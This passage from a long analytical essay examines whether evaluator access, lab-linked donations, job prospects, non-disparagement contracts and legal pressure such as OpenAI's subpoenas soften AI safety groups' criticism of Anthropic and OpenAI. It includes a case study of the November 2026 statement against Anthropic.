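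Labs also risk their reputations if they cut off a critical evaluator. Anthropic has publicly committed to stronger outside assessment and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. If it dropped METR a week after a damning report, that pledge would look worthless. A little-known small evaluator lacks this protection because hardly anyone would notice if a lab ignored its next request for access.

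### How this differs from hoping for a job

In the previous section's model, a researcher who doesn't want a lab job loses no job prospects by publishing criticism. If publishing is worth 10 points to her and its other downsides subtract 3, she publishes and gains 7 points.

Now suppose she works for an evaluator whose access to a lab is worth 200 points, because a dozen colleagues depend on it. Her manager thinks the lab is 90% likely to renew that access if she stays quiet and 85% likely if she publishes. By publishing, the organisation would lose an expected 10 points, more than the 7 she would gain, so the manager asks her not to publish. Nobody in this example is thinking about their own career, and the manager may sincerely believe that continued access will do more for the public than one critique.

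A manager can also restrain staff through general rules, without discussing a particular criticism. METR tells its staff to base comments about labs on public information only. Staff may point out that a lab's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, but the rules ask them to avoid blanket statements outside official communications, such as the claim that a certain lab has nothing close to some level of capability. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews. These rules are meant to prevent leaks, and a lab would be foolish to share secrets with an organisation that had no such rules. They apply equally to all employees, whether they hope to join Anthropic or think it should shut down.

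The usual remedies for a conflict of interest don't help much here. Apollo can take someone with a financial interest in a lab off an evaluation of it, but that doesn't address a dependence on the lab that the whole organization shares. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that standard, unless free tokens count as financial support. It is harder to argue that six people working on Anthropic's hardware are operationally independent of the company.

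Embedding also combines the two pressures. Hiring managers told MATS that they trusted their own experience of working with a candidate above everything else. An embedded evaluator gives people at the lab weeks or months of that experience while she protects her employer's access, so she is in effect being assessed for a job even if she isn't seeking one.

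## Money from labs and their employees

Money from a lab or its employees could soften a nonprofit's criticism of that lab even if the nonprofit never needed the lab's models and none of its staff wanted to work there. From outside, this would look much like the effect of job hopes, since both predict mild criticism. But a donation helps pay all the nonprofit's staff, including any who think the lab should shut down, while a job offer goes to one researcher.

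This difference suggests a way to tell the effect of job hopes from the effect of money. If job hopes soften criticism, people who want to join a lab should be milder than colleagues at the same nonprofit who don't, whereas if money softens it, the difference should show up between organisations with different donors. Dan Hendrycks of CAIS claims that groups feared losing funding, a fear that would remain even if the labs stopped hiring.

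Money can also cause a selection effect. Suppose two nonprofits have ten researchers each, and one group is harsh about the labs while the other is mild. Donors prefer the mild group and give it enough to hire ten more people who share its staff's views. Harsh critics fall from half of the researchers to a third. The donors may have preferred the mild group only because they thought it did better work.

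### What Anthropic and its staff have promised

Most of the new money would come from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after it sold them to investors at $83 each. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways those shares could end up funding charity.

One source of lab money is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, announced on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Because Anthropic owns the fund outright, any grant from it would come from a lab.

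Lab employees are a second source of money. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity under a company programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff.

The third is the personal wealth of Anthropic's seven founders, who have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued these pledges at $37.8 billion. By November, they were worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

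| Source | Value at $83 a share | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has put the shares in the fund but announced no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | Follows the staff pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders may have to hold their shares for up to a year |

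The two staff figures are rough because they are scaled down from an estimate TechCrunch made when the shares traded at about $95. Anthropic has said that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

The founders' pledges are the largest item and the least certain. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic had told investors that the pledges were voluntary and revocable, and that the founders had not decided when to give or to whom. Fortune (2026) reported in January that, according to critics, most billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, a similar promise, had not followed through.

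All of this wealth is in Anthropic shares, so its value rises and falls with the company's. When the share price fell between 19 and 23 November, the pledges and the fund, not counting the founders, lost about $12 billion. A nonprofit hoping for some of the money therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. This is a weak reason to soften an ordinary finding, because most evaluations couldn't move the share price. It would be a stronger reason if the finding were serious enough to delay a major model.

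### What has been paid

Far less money has left the company so far. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. It pledged $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter and other local causes. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, which places early-career workers in nonprofits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that at least 400 host organisations will each get $10,000 and free use of Claude.

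None of these gifts pays anyone to check Anthropic's models. Public First Action comes closest to oversight, but it works on laws for the whole industry.

In late February, before the listing, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, which gave some of them cash to donate. There doesn't seem to be a public figure for how much of the proceeds they gave to AI safety groups.

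People were already complaining about timid criticism in 2024, so the November listing can't explain those complaints. But a nonprofit may start to behave differently once it expects a donation, just as a researcher may watch her words years before she applies for a job. Pollard describes charities, mostly outside AI, that expect a windfall and have spent months preparing for it.

### Who would accept the money

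Anthropic wants its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, as acknowledging that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

Nonprofits have quite different rules about taking money from labs and their employees. METR takes no money from AI companies, and it told Transformer that it also refuses donations from their executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Read literally, that rule would allow a donation from an Anthropic engineer METR has never met, but METR added that it has generally been much stricter in practice and has turned donations down. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large labs. In March, CAIS, MIRI and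 the research group FAR AI had no published policy on donations from lab employees.

A rule about direct donations can also miss money that passes through an intermediary. Staff can put shares in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants, and there is no legal deadline for paying the money out. They can also give to a large funder that chooses the recipients. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the best placed to receive such gifts, and it invites people giving more than $250,000 a year to join its funds.

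Coefficient already has close ties to Anthropic. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. This addresses their personal financial interest, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, bad news that lowered Anthropic's value would leave it with less money to give away. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

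Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She may be right, but a funder with no ties to any lab could also think that campaigning for a pause was a poor use of money. Transformer reported her accusation and disclosed that Coefficient is its primary funder. Its decision to publish is slight evidence that an organisation can take a funder's money and still print criticism of it.

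### Could employees' giving capture the overseers?

Soon after Transformer's article appeared, a critic argued in an online essay that Anthropic's staff could become the main supporters of the groups meant to oversee it. The critic traces this to effective altruism, a movement that looks for causes where money and work do the most good. The movement ranked AI safety near the top, so some members took jobs at AI companies, a few of which became enormously valuable. Staff at those companies now give through channels the movement built, and some recipients evaluate the donors' own employer.

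Donors who work together, have the same friends and own stock in the same company will tend to like the same charities, even if nobody plans it or threatens anyone. On this account, groups whose work fits with Anthropic continuing to build AI will grow, and groups that think Anthropic should slow down or stop will not.

The critic admitted that the weakest step in the argument was from many separate gifts to control over the recipients, and proposed a test for it. By this test, a group has been captured once it needs the money too much to publish something that seriously threatens the funder, even if it currently has nothing of that kind to publish. This is a sensible worry about how institutions work, but it is hard to check, because a group that has found nothing seriously wrong publishes the same things as one that has found a serious problem and wouldn't dare report it.

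To make the idea more testable, the critic offered some predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up a dominant share of AI safety nonprofits' funding, perhaps over 40%.
- Groups that recommend binding limits on frontier AI will see their funding grow more slowly than average.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds a lot of money from governments or others outside the industry.

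The first would show that groups depend on the money, but not that they keep quiet because of it. The second could come true because donors honestly disagree with those groups. The third would be a strange sign of capture, since METR would be falling behind because it refused the money. If all three came true, AI safety groups that criticise labs would probably make up a smaller share of the field, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone had held back criticism.

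One reply is that employees can disagree with their company. The critic conceded that some of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees dislike its decisions and might fund its opponents. Staff at drug companies give to groups that criticise the drug industry. A commenter added that the staff's shared outlook may come from hiring, because most people who join Anthropic already believe in its approach. If so, their donations would still favour groups that agree with Anthropic, but out of conviction rather than to protect their wealth.

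This reply works better for engineers than for founders. As Sataua explains, the founders together control just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes while holding at least 2% of the shares he or she held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still help run the company that a grantee was evaluating.

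Donors may also want the labs watched. In an October reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Dario Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised almost daily. Anthropic said of its $40 million gift to Public First Action that effective governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and the money is evidence that it is sincere. But supporting rules for every frontier lab is much easier for Anthropic than paying someone to investigate whether Anthropic broke a promise. A better test would be whether its staff keep funding a group after it publishes something damaging to the company.

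Other funders include governments, which pay for their own AI safety institutes, and some older foundations with no roots in effective altruism, which have begun to support the field. Donors have also committed large sums to METR despite its restrictive rules. A lot of Anthropic's money may go to malaria, poverty or animal welfare rather than AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that capture is inevitable, but they may not matter much because the sums are so large. The staff pledges and Anthropic's match come to about $66 billion at the listing price. If AI safety groups received only 1% of that, they would get $660 million, about nine times the $71 million that METR's donors committed in six months. Other funders would have to grow very fast to keep up.

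### What studies of industry money have measured

Researchers have tracked industry money in AI better than they have measured its effects. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using data up to 2022, and identified company funding from the papers' acknowledgements. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures, since authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder.

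The company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding. That comparison is misleading, because their method in effect required 570 citations for a company-funded paper to count as highly cited and 893 for a paper with other funding.

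One study found that company-funded papers were slightly more likely than other papers to cite company-funded work. But publicly funded and unfunded papers tended even more strongly to cite their own kind, so this is weak evidence that company money creates a closed circle.

The study's main limitation as evidence of softened criticism is that citations measure how much attention a paper gets. A paper that attacked Google while taking its money would score well if enough people cited it. The study also covers conference papers, whereas nonprofits usually publish their judgements of labs in reports on their own websites. Gnewuch and Ruas mention a more relevant earlier study, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. That figure measures how common the conflict of interest is, but not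 whether it led those authors to leave anything out.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how money could matter but doesn't measure its effect. It describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers who already hold views it likes and then leaves them alone. The researchers stay honest, but the money helps them publish and win promotion, so their views become more prominent. This is the imaginary case of the two nonprofits, but with a company deliberately choosing whom to fund.

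Their clearest worked example from technology concerns research by Meta and its academic partners. One study found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump after people stopped using the company's platform. The result would have passed the usual statistical test, but it failed after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Meta's researchers had used looser standards when reporting that its products did good. The correction is good practice by itself, but the uneven standards made benefits easier to establish than harms.

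Neither paper compares what AI safety groups with and without lab money say about the labs. The nearest evidence comes from other industries. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite findings that research funded by drug and device makers reports better results for their products, and that scientists with tobacco money were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer. But those companies were paying for research on their own products, a much closer tie than an engineer's donation to a nonprofit's general budget. Apollo Research's paid work for labs is more like that industry-funded research, though its fees don't depend on the results.

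## What researchers and organisations say about their own silence

A researcher's own admission that she held back a criticism is better evidence than a colleague's report of what she told him in private. Guesses about other people's motives are weaker still, and most of the 2024 argument about jobs consisted of guesses. METR's note on its Frontier Risk Report is first-hand, but it concerns METR's relations with companies rather than anyone's career. The most prominent recent claim, Dan Hendrycks's account of why some AI safety groups wouldn't sign a statement against Anthropic, is a report of private conversations.

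### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared online on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be first to build recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that builds better AI, even though the company has warned that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

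The organisers say in their introduction that they singled out Anthropic, though its rivals are in the same race, because only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company.

CAIS's announcement was more specific. It alleged that Anthropic had pitched recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

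The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says CAIS "joined a rare coalition", which makes CAIS sound like one member among many. But Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote six days later that CAIS had led the statement.

The website listed 92 people on the first day. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, put the total at about 430 by the following evening, and CAIS counted more than 1,000 by 24 November.

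About half of the original 92 signatories were professors, many of them in subjects far from AI. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Nobody gave a frontier lab as their current employer, though Gretchen Krueger used to be a researcher at OpenAI.

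Some of the signatories went further in their own statements, so whatever keeps some people in AI safety quiet doesn't silence everyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, called Anthropic the "most guilty" of the AI companies that endanger everyone to enrich themselves. Anthony Aguirre, its president, said that Anthropic's safety commitments were "not worth the blogs they are posted on".

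### What Hendrycks said about the groups that didn't sign

In a post that a news aggregator carried, Hendrycks said that many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt they could not sign it without risking "relationships or future funding". He did not name the groups or describe any threat by Anthropic.

Hendrycks runs CAIS, so he was well placed to hear why people refused. But he didn't say how many groups he meant by "numerous", how many groups CAIS had asked, or whether the groups brought up funding themselves or agreed when someone else suggested it.

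People also tend to turn down invitations with the excuse least likely to offend. The director of a small nonprofit might think the statement unfair but tell Hendrycks that she agrees with much of it and can't risk upsetting her funders. He would then wrongly count her as an ally silenced by fear. Conversely, a director who is afraid of losing money might complain about the wording because that sounds more principled, and Hendrycks wouldn't count her among those silenced by fear.

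He has interests of his own. Some of the best-known people in his field didn't sign the statement he organised, and he would naturally prefer to believe that they secretly agree with him. He also became a safety adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, in 2023, for a token salary of one dollar. If he still had that role when the statement came out, he had a tie to a company that could benefit from damage to Anthropic's reputation. These interests are good reasons to want more detail from him, but they aren't evidence that he made the conversations up.

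Even if Hendrycks is right, his claim gives little support to the argument about jobs. "Future funding" means money for an organisation, not a job for a researcher. "Relationships" is vaguer and could mean access to models, friendships with lab staff, or the goodwill of somebody who might later give a reference. Only the last has much to do with hiring.

Hendrycks was also describing decisions by groups. A nonprofit can lose a donor or its access to a model, but its director and staff could also apply for jobs at Anthropic, and the director may worry about their prospects as well as her own. She would be unlikely to tell Hendrycks so, since protecting the organisation is a much more respectable reason for refusing than protecting a career. His not mentioning jobs is therefore only weak evidence that they played no part.

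### Which safety groups were missing

Outsiders can at least see from the launch-day list which groups' leaders signed the statement. The table covers some of the better-known groups.

| Main work | Leader on the launch-day list | No leader on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning, or research combined with a lot of public advocacy | CAIS, MIRI, Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI US | Encode |
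| Technical research or testing models | Center for Human-Compatible AI (at the University of California, Berkeley) | METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, FAR AI |

MIRI's signatory was its president, Nate Soares. People from any of the missing groups may have signed later, when the list was ten times as long.

The signatories roughly fit Hendrycks's claim. The campaigners, who need little from labs, signed, but the groups that work closely with labs did not. Some technical safety researchers did sign, including Stephen Casper of Harvard and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, but both have university posts and so depend less on the labs or their donors.

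METR would probably not have signed the declaration even if it feared nothing. Companies and governments are supposed to trust its verdicts, and in November it agreed with Anthropic that one kind of catastrophic risk was low. If it then declared Anthropic unsafe, it could hardly expect people to treat its next review as impartial. Its rule against blanket statements would probably discourage individual staff from signing too. Either fear or neutrality could explain why METR didn't sign, so we can infer almost nothing about its motive from its absence.

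Although METR stayed off the list, the Future of Life Institute used METR's November finding about the speed-up at Anthropic as evidence against the company.

Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, shows even more clearly that people missing from the launch-day list weren't necessarily silent. In October its chief strategy officer, Nathan Calvin, publicly objected to draft legislation that Anthropic had secretly circulated to US lawmakers, and asked why anyone should trust the company, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). His name was not on the list a month later.

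The statement also combines about six claims, any of which a researcher might reject: that Anthropic is racing to build what it warns about, trades on its safety reputation, has quietly weakened its pledges, has lobbied in its own interest, is not a safe company, and is recklessly amassing power that people must deny it. If a researcher had a 90% chance of accepting each claim, independently of the others, she would have about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of accepting all six. The true chance would be higher, because someone who accepts one of these claims is more likely to accept the others. But a researcher could easily be very critical of Anthropic and still disagree that it weakened its pledges "quietly".

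Some of those who refused to sign may have read a different version of the statement. The Future of Life Institute quotes it as a call to "curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject its bid for technological dominance, but the published version contains neither phrase. If the quotation comes from an earlier draft, people who turned that draft down were objecting to words that the final signatories never endorsed.

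Others may have disliked singling out one company. In *Anthropic delenda est* (Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed"), Elmore says people ask her why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse AI companies. She answers that Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, and adds a harm of its own by persuading people that it can do so safely. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful of a reckless group could agree that it does the same harm as the others and still see no sense in a campaign that spares its rivals.

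The coalition itself could put people off. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying that its members "disagree on almost everything", which he meant as a strength. An AI safety researcher may not want her name next to Verdon's, because he has spent years arguing against slowing AI down.

A reader can also accept a critic's evidence but dislike how the critic uses it. In an online discussion of another long critique of Anthropic, one reader agreed that it documented various shady things the company had done. But he thought the post was written to lower people's trust in Anthropic, and that it should instead have tried to work out what had happened, including whether the company's leaders had simply changed their minds. Someone with that view could decline to sign the November statement for that reason rather than out of fear.

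Nobody who declined to sign seems to have explained why in public, so for this statement these remain possible reasons rather than known ones.

### Why people refused to sign a different statement

There is better information about an earlier petition. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, an essay co-written by someone using the name Ishual, answers the objections that came up when the organisers privately circulated a statement in favour of a ban. They sent it to people who had done technical research on AI safety, mostly outside the frontier labs. Some of these people agreed with the view but still wouldn't sign.

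Many of their reasons were about the statement's text. They found a term ambiguous, preferred their own wording, or wanted it to mention a concern of theirs. Some objected to a permanent ban, although the organisers replied that the statement didn't mention permanence. Others said they already spoke publicly about the risks, that they weren't really experts, or that taking a position on policy needed more thought than giving an opinion on facts.

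A few of the reasons were closer to fear. Some people didn't want to expose themselves publicly. Some thought the AI safety community had limited political capital and should save it for after a catastrophe. The organisers also mention worries about attacks on the reputation of a signer or the community. In their list, nobody refused because they hoped for a job at a lab.

That is only weak evidence against the argument about jobs. The organisers collected objections to rebut them, not to survey opinion, and they give no numbers. Someone who refused for the sake of her career might well have cited an ambiguous term instead. A call for a ban also accuses no particular lab, unlike the attack on Anthropic.

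The essay is more useful as a check on Hendrycks. It shows that people who agree with the core of a statement refuse to sign it for various ordinary reasons, so refusing after agreeing in private isn't enough to show fear. One commenter blamed the method and thought the organisers should have asked researchers what they would sign before writing anything, as he believed CAIS had done for its 2023 sentence on extinction.

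Ishual's essay also describes how people can stay silent without any threat from a lab. Most people in a group can believe something while each wrongly thinks the rest disagree, so nobody wants to speak first. The essay suggests that people make conditional promises, agreeing to sign only if a certain number of their peers do. Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, made a similar offer to company employees who feared a backlash for signing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. They could email him a promise to sign if, for example, ten colleagues did.

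Tegmark evidently expected some employees to be afraid, but his offer doesn't show that any were. Making the same offer to the groups Hendrycks described would have been informative. If they were only afraid of standing alone, many should have accepted. If they still refused, they might have disagreed with the statement or feared a funder who could easily drop them all at once and give the money to somebody else.

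### First-hand accounts

The most direct testimony about jobs and criticism comes from someone who already had a lab job. He was replying to *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an essay that urges researchers, including those at labs, to speak out. He said he disagreed with its recommendations and didn't intend to follow them. He added that even if he had agreed, such statements would either go unnoticed or be "costly to my ability to have an impact inside the lab", because colleagues would be annoyed about the trouble the statements might cause.

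He wasn't censoring himself, since he didn't believe the thing he declined to say. But he openly said that he feared losing influence, rather than his salary or his job, if he did believe it and said it.

His comment makes it more believable that an outsider would keep quiet because she hopes to do good inside a lab later, but we can't tell from it how many outsiders think this way.

Lab staff who want to talk to journalists face tighter limits. In a related online discussion, one participant said that people who cause a mess in the media stop getting permission to do media work. He thought giving an interview without permission was much more serious than posting something provocative online. Another commenter recommended writing an internal memo instead, arguing that a lab would resist public pressure but might listen to its own staff. Independent researchers don't need a lab's permission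 to give interviews, so these accounts mainly show what they would give up by taking a job there.

Two researchers outside the labs wrote a paper criticising the methods of existential risk studies, the field concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The paper did not criticise a lab, but one of them wrote in a public post that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Some of those arguments were about whether funders in effective altruism would turn against them and their institutions. She added that academics shouldn't have to worry about their careers because they disagree with funders.

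This is strong evidence that people close to AI safety have worried about the bad consequences of criticism, and that some of those consequences were real. It also shows that two people weren't silenced. Like Hendrycks's groups, they were concerned about funders and relationships, and they don't mention a job at an AI company.

No independent researcher seems to have said publicly that she withheld a criticism because she hoped to work at a lab. Such an admission would be surprising, because she would have to reveal the criticism to the lab and admit to everyone else that she had put her career first. The people most likely to make one have since given up on lab jobs, and some of them may misremember their motives. So the lack of admissions is only weak evidence against the claim that hopes of a lab job soften criticism.

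An anonymous survey could do better, particularly if it protected people who gave an embarrassing answer. Social scientists have a standard trick for this. Each researcher privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers "yes" whatever the truth is. If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she has withheld a criticism of a lab in the past year to protect her chance of a job there. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the overall rate is easy to work out. If t is the true share who have held back, the share who answer "yes" should be

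0.5 + 0.5t

If 60% answered "yes", t would be 20%.

But the coin makes the result much less precise. With 100 respondents, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 39%. Surveying 1,000 people would cut the margin to about 6 points, but it might be hard to find that many at independent alignment nonprofits. The survey would also miss people who hadn't noticed their opinion of a lab softening.

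## How labs have responded to criticism

The groups that stayed off the November statement may have feared a response that labs don't make. Hiring decisions are mostly private, but labs have also responded to critics through contracts, legal demands and public replies, which leave a record. That record is fullest for OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has responded more harshly than Anthropic.

### Contracts that forbade criticism

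A non-disparagement agreement is a contract term that forbids someone to criticise a company. It can cover even true statements, so it is much stricter than defamation law. Companies often put one in a severance agreement, in which a departing employee gives up some rights in exchange for money.

OpenAI's exit terms became public in May 2024, after researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had left the company and refused to sign them. The terms barred former staff from ever criticising OpenAI or revealing that the ban existed. Anyone who didn't sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo expected his refusal to cost him most of his family's wealth.

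Within weeks, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take back their shares. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the company had also promised not to criticize them. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #15*, credits OpenAI with moving quickly to fix the problem after Kokotajlo spoke out.

Anthropic's terms became public in the summer of 2024. That July, one of its co-founders publicly acknowledged them and explained what the company was doing about them.

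| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Departing staff generally | Staff who accepted severance agreements, and some employees outside the US |
| Cost of refusing | Shares already earned | Presumably the severance pay (Anthropic says it never tied the terms to earned shares) |
| Could people reveal the ban? | No | Disputed |
| What the company did | Released most former staff and dropped the ban from its standard exit papers | Began removing the terms in June 2024, and promised not to enforce them against people raising safety concerns |

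The Anthropic co-founder said that people were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Mikhail Samin, a persistent critic of Anthropic, calls the claim of ambiguity "a straightforward lie". He cites former employees who say that their agreements explicitly required secrecy, and that Anthropic refused at least one request to change the terms. He also says that Anthropic backed down only after the outcry over OpenAI.

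The dates fit that last charge, since Anthropic started removing the terms just after OpenAI's became a scandal. Both accounts of the wording could be true if the agreements varied. "Unclear" would describe an explicit ban poorly, but it would be a lie only if the co-founder knew what those particular agreements said.

It is harder to be sure what departing staff sign today. In October 2024 Anthropic promised in its responsible scaling policy that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose the clause. But Anthropic has since rewritten that policy, so a researcher with a job offer would have to check her own contract. California has also passed SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers at large AI companies. It covers reports to the authorities or to managers about serious danger, but does not give staff a general right to criticise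 their employer in public.

None of these contracts bound independent researchers who had never worked at a lab. But some people move from labs to nonprofits, and those who had signed such a term would still have been bound by it. They couldn't tell their new colleagues about the ban, so the colleagues might have mistaken their silence about their old employer for tact.

The effect on someone who hopes to join a lab is less obvious. If she expects the job to take away her freedom to speak later, she will value it less, and so has less to lose by criticising the lab now. In the earlier example, the imaginary researcher stood to lose 15 points in job prospects by publishing because she valued the job at 100 points. If the prospect of later silence makes the job worth only 40 points to her, she stands to lose only 6. Her other losses from publishing add 3, for a total of 9, and she values speaking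 at 10, so she now publishes.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has also used the courts against outsiders. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, partly over its plan to convert from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. Encode, which was not a party to the case, had filed a "friend of the court" brief supporting some of his arguments.

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August 2025, one on Encode and one on Nathan Calvin himself, who was then Encode's general counsel. Calvin says a sheriff's deputy brought his to the door as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

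In several of the nine requests, OpenAI asked about Musk, including whether he had helped found Encode or given it money. Other requests were much broader. They covered the name of every funder, with amounts and dates, and all documents about OpenAI's governance. They also covered everything Encode had on SB 53, which California's legislature was still debating. Current or former OpenAI employees may well have talked to Encode about the bill in confidence, and those documents could have identified them.

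OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group; its founder, Tyler Johnston; the campaign group Ekō; and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* also lists the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity as a recipient. Johnston says OpenAI demanded his group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

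OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoenas as a routine step. He argued that Encode had involved itself in a lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was funding or directing Encode. He said that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers on each side then negotiate them down. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53.

Kwon was answering a public post in which Calvin had said that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken with the group. Calvin believed OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

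Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, checked Kwon's explanation against the list of recipients. LASST, the Midas Project and Ekō had filed nothing in the Musk case. Like Encode, all three had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and publicly criticised Musk. Encode's brief had already included information about its funding. Page had worked with several of these groups, so he wasn't neutral, but anyone can check most of his points.

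His evidence makes it hard to believe that OpenAI only wanted to learn about Musk, but it doesn't prove that anyone there set out to frighten critics. Timothy Lee, a journalist who had covered such cases for 20 years, had never heard of a company behaving like this, but thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon defended the requests twice instead of giving that explanation and apologising, so other critics could reasonably expect OpenAI to make similar requests again.

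In a later explanation, OpenAI put more weight on money. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, told The Decoder that the public should know whether the groups' backers owned stakes in OpenAI's competitors. That is a fair question, since much of the field's money comes from people with shares in Anthropic. But OpenAI could have asked it without demanding a small charity's correspondence about a bill.

Encode did not have to hand over its private communications. Its lawyers objected to the subpoenas, and Calvin says OpenAI never answered. But responding still took time and legal work from a group with three full-time staff, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. In the earlier model, these burdens belong in C, the other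 costs of speaking, and they would deter even someone who had no wish to work at OpenAI.

Calvin held back part of the story for about two months, until after California's governor had signed SB 53, because he didn't want to distract from the bill. That was a tactical choice rather than silence caused by fear. Johnston said the pressure hadn't worked on him but might have if he had been less experienced or more easily intimidated, and we are unlikely to hear from any group that it did work on.

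Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that the company must not become "a frightening power". He introduced this as "possibly a risk to my whole career", so he thought public criticism could damage his career even though he was senior, but he criticised the company anyway. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind publicly questioned Kwon's explanation too, but he was criticising his employer's rival, which is usually much safer.

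### Amodei's reply to Calvin

A year later Calvin criticised Anthropic over its leaked draft of a federal AI bill. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The bill would also have overridden many state laws.

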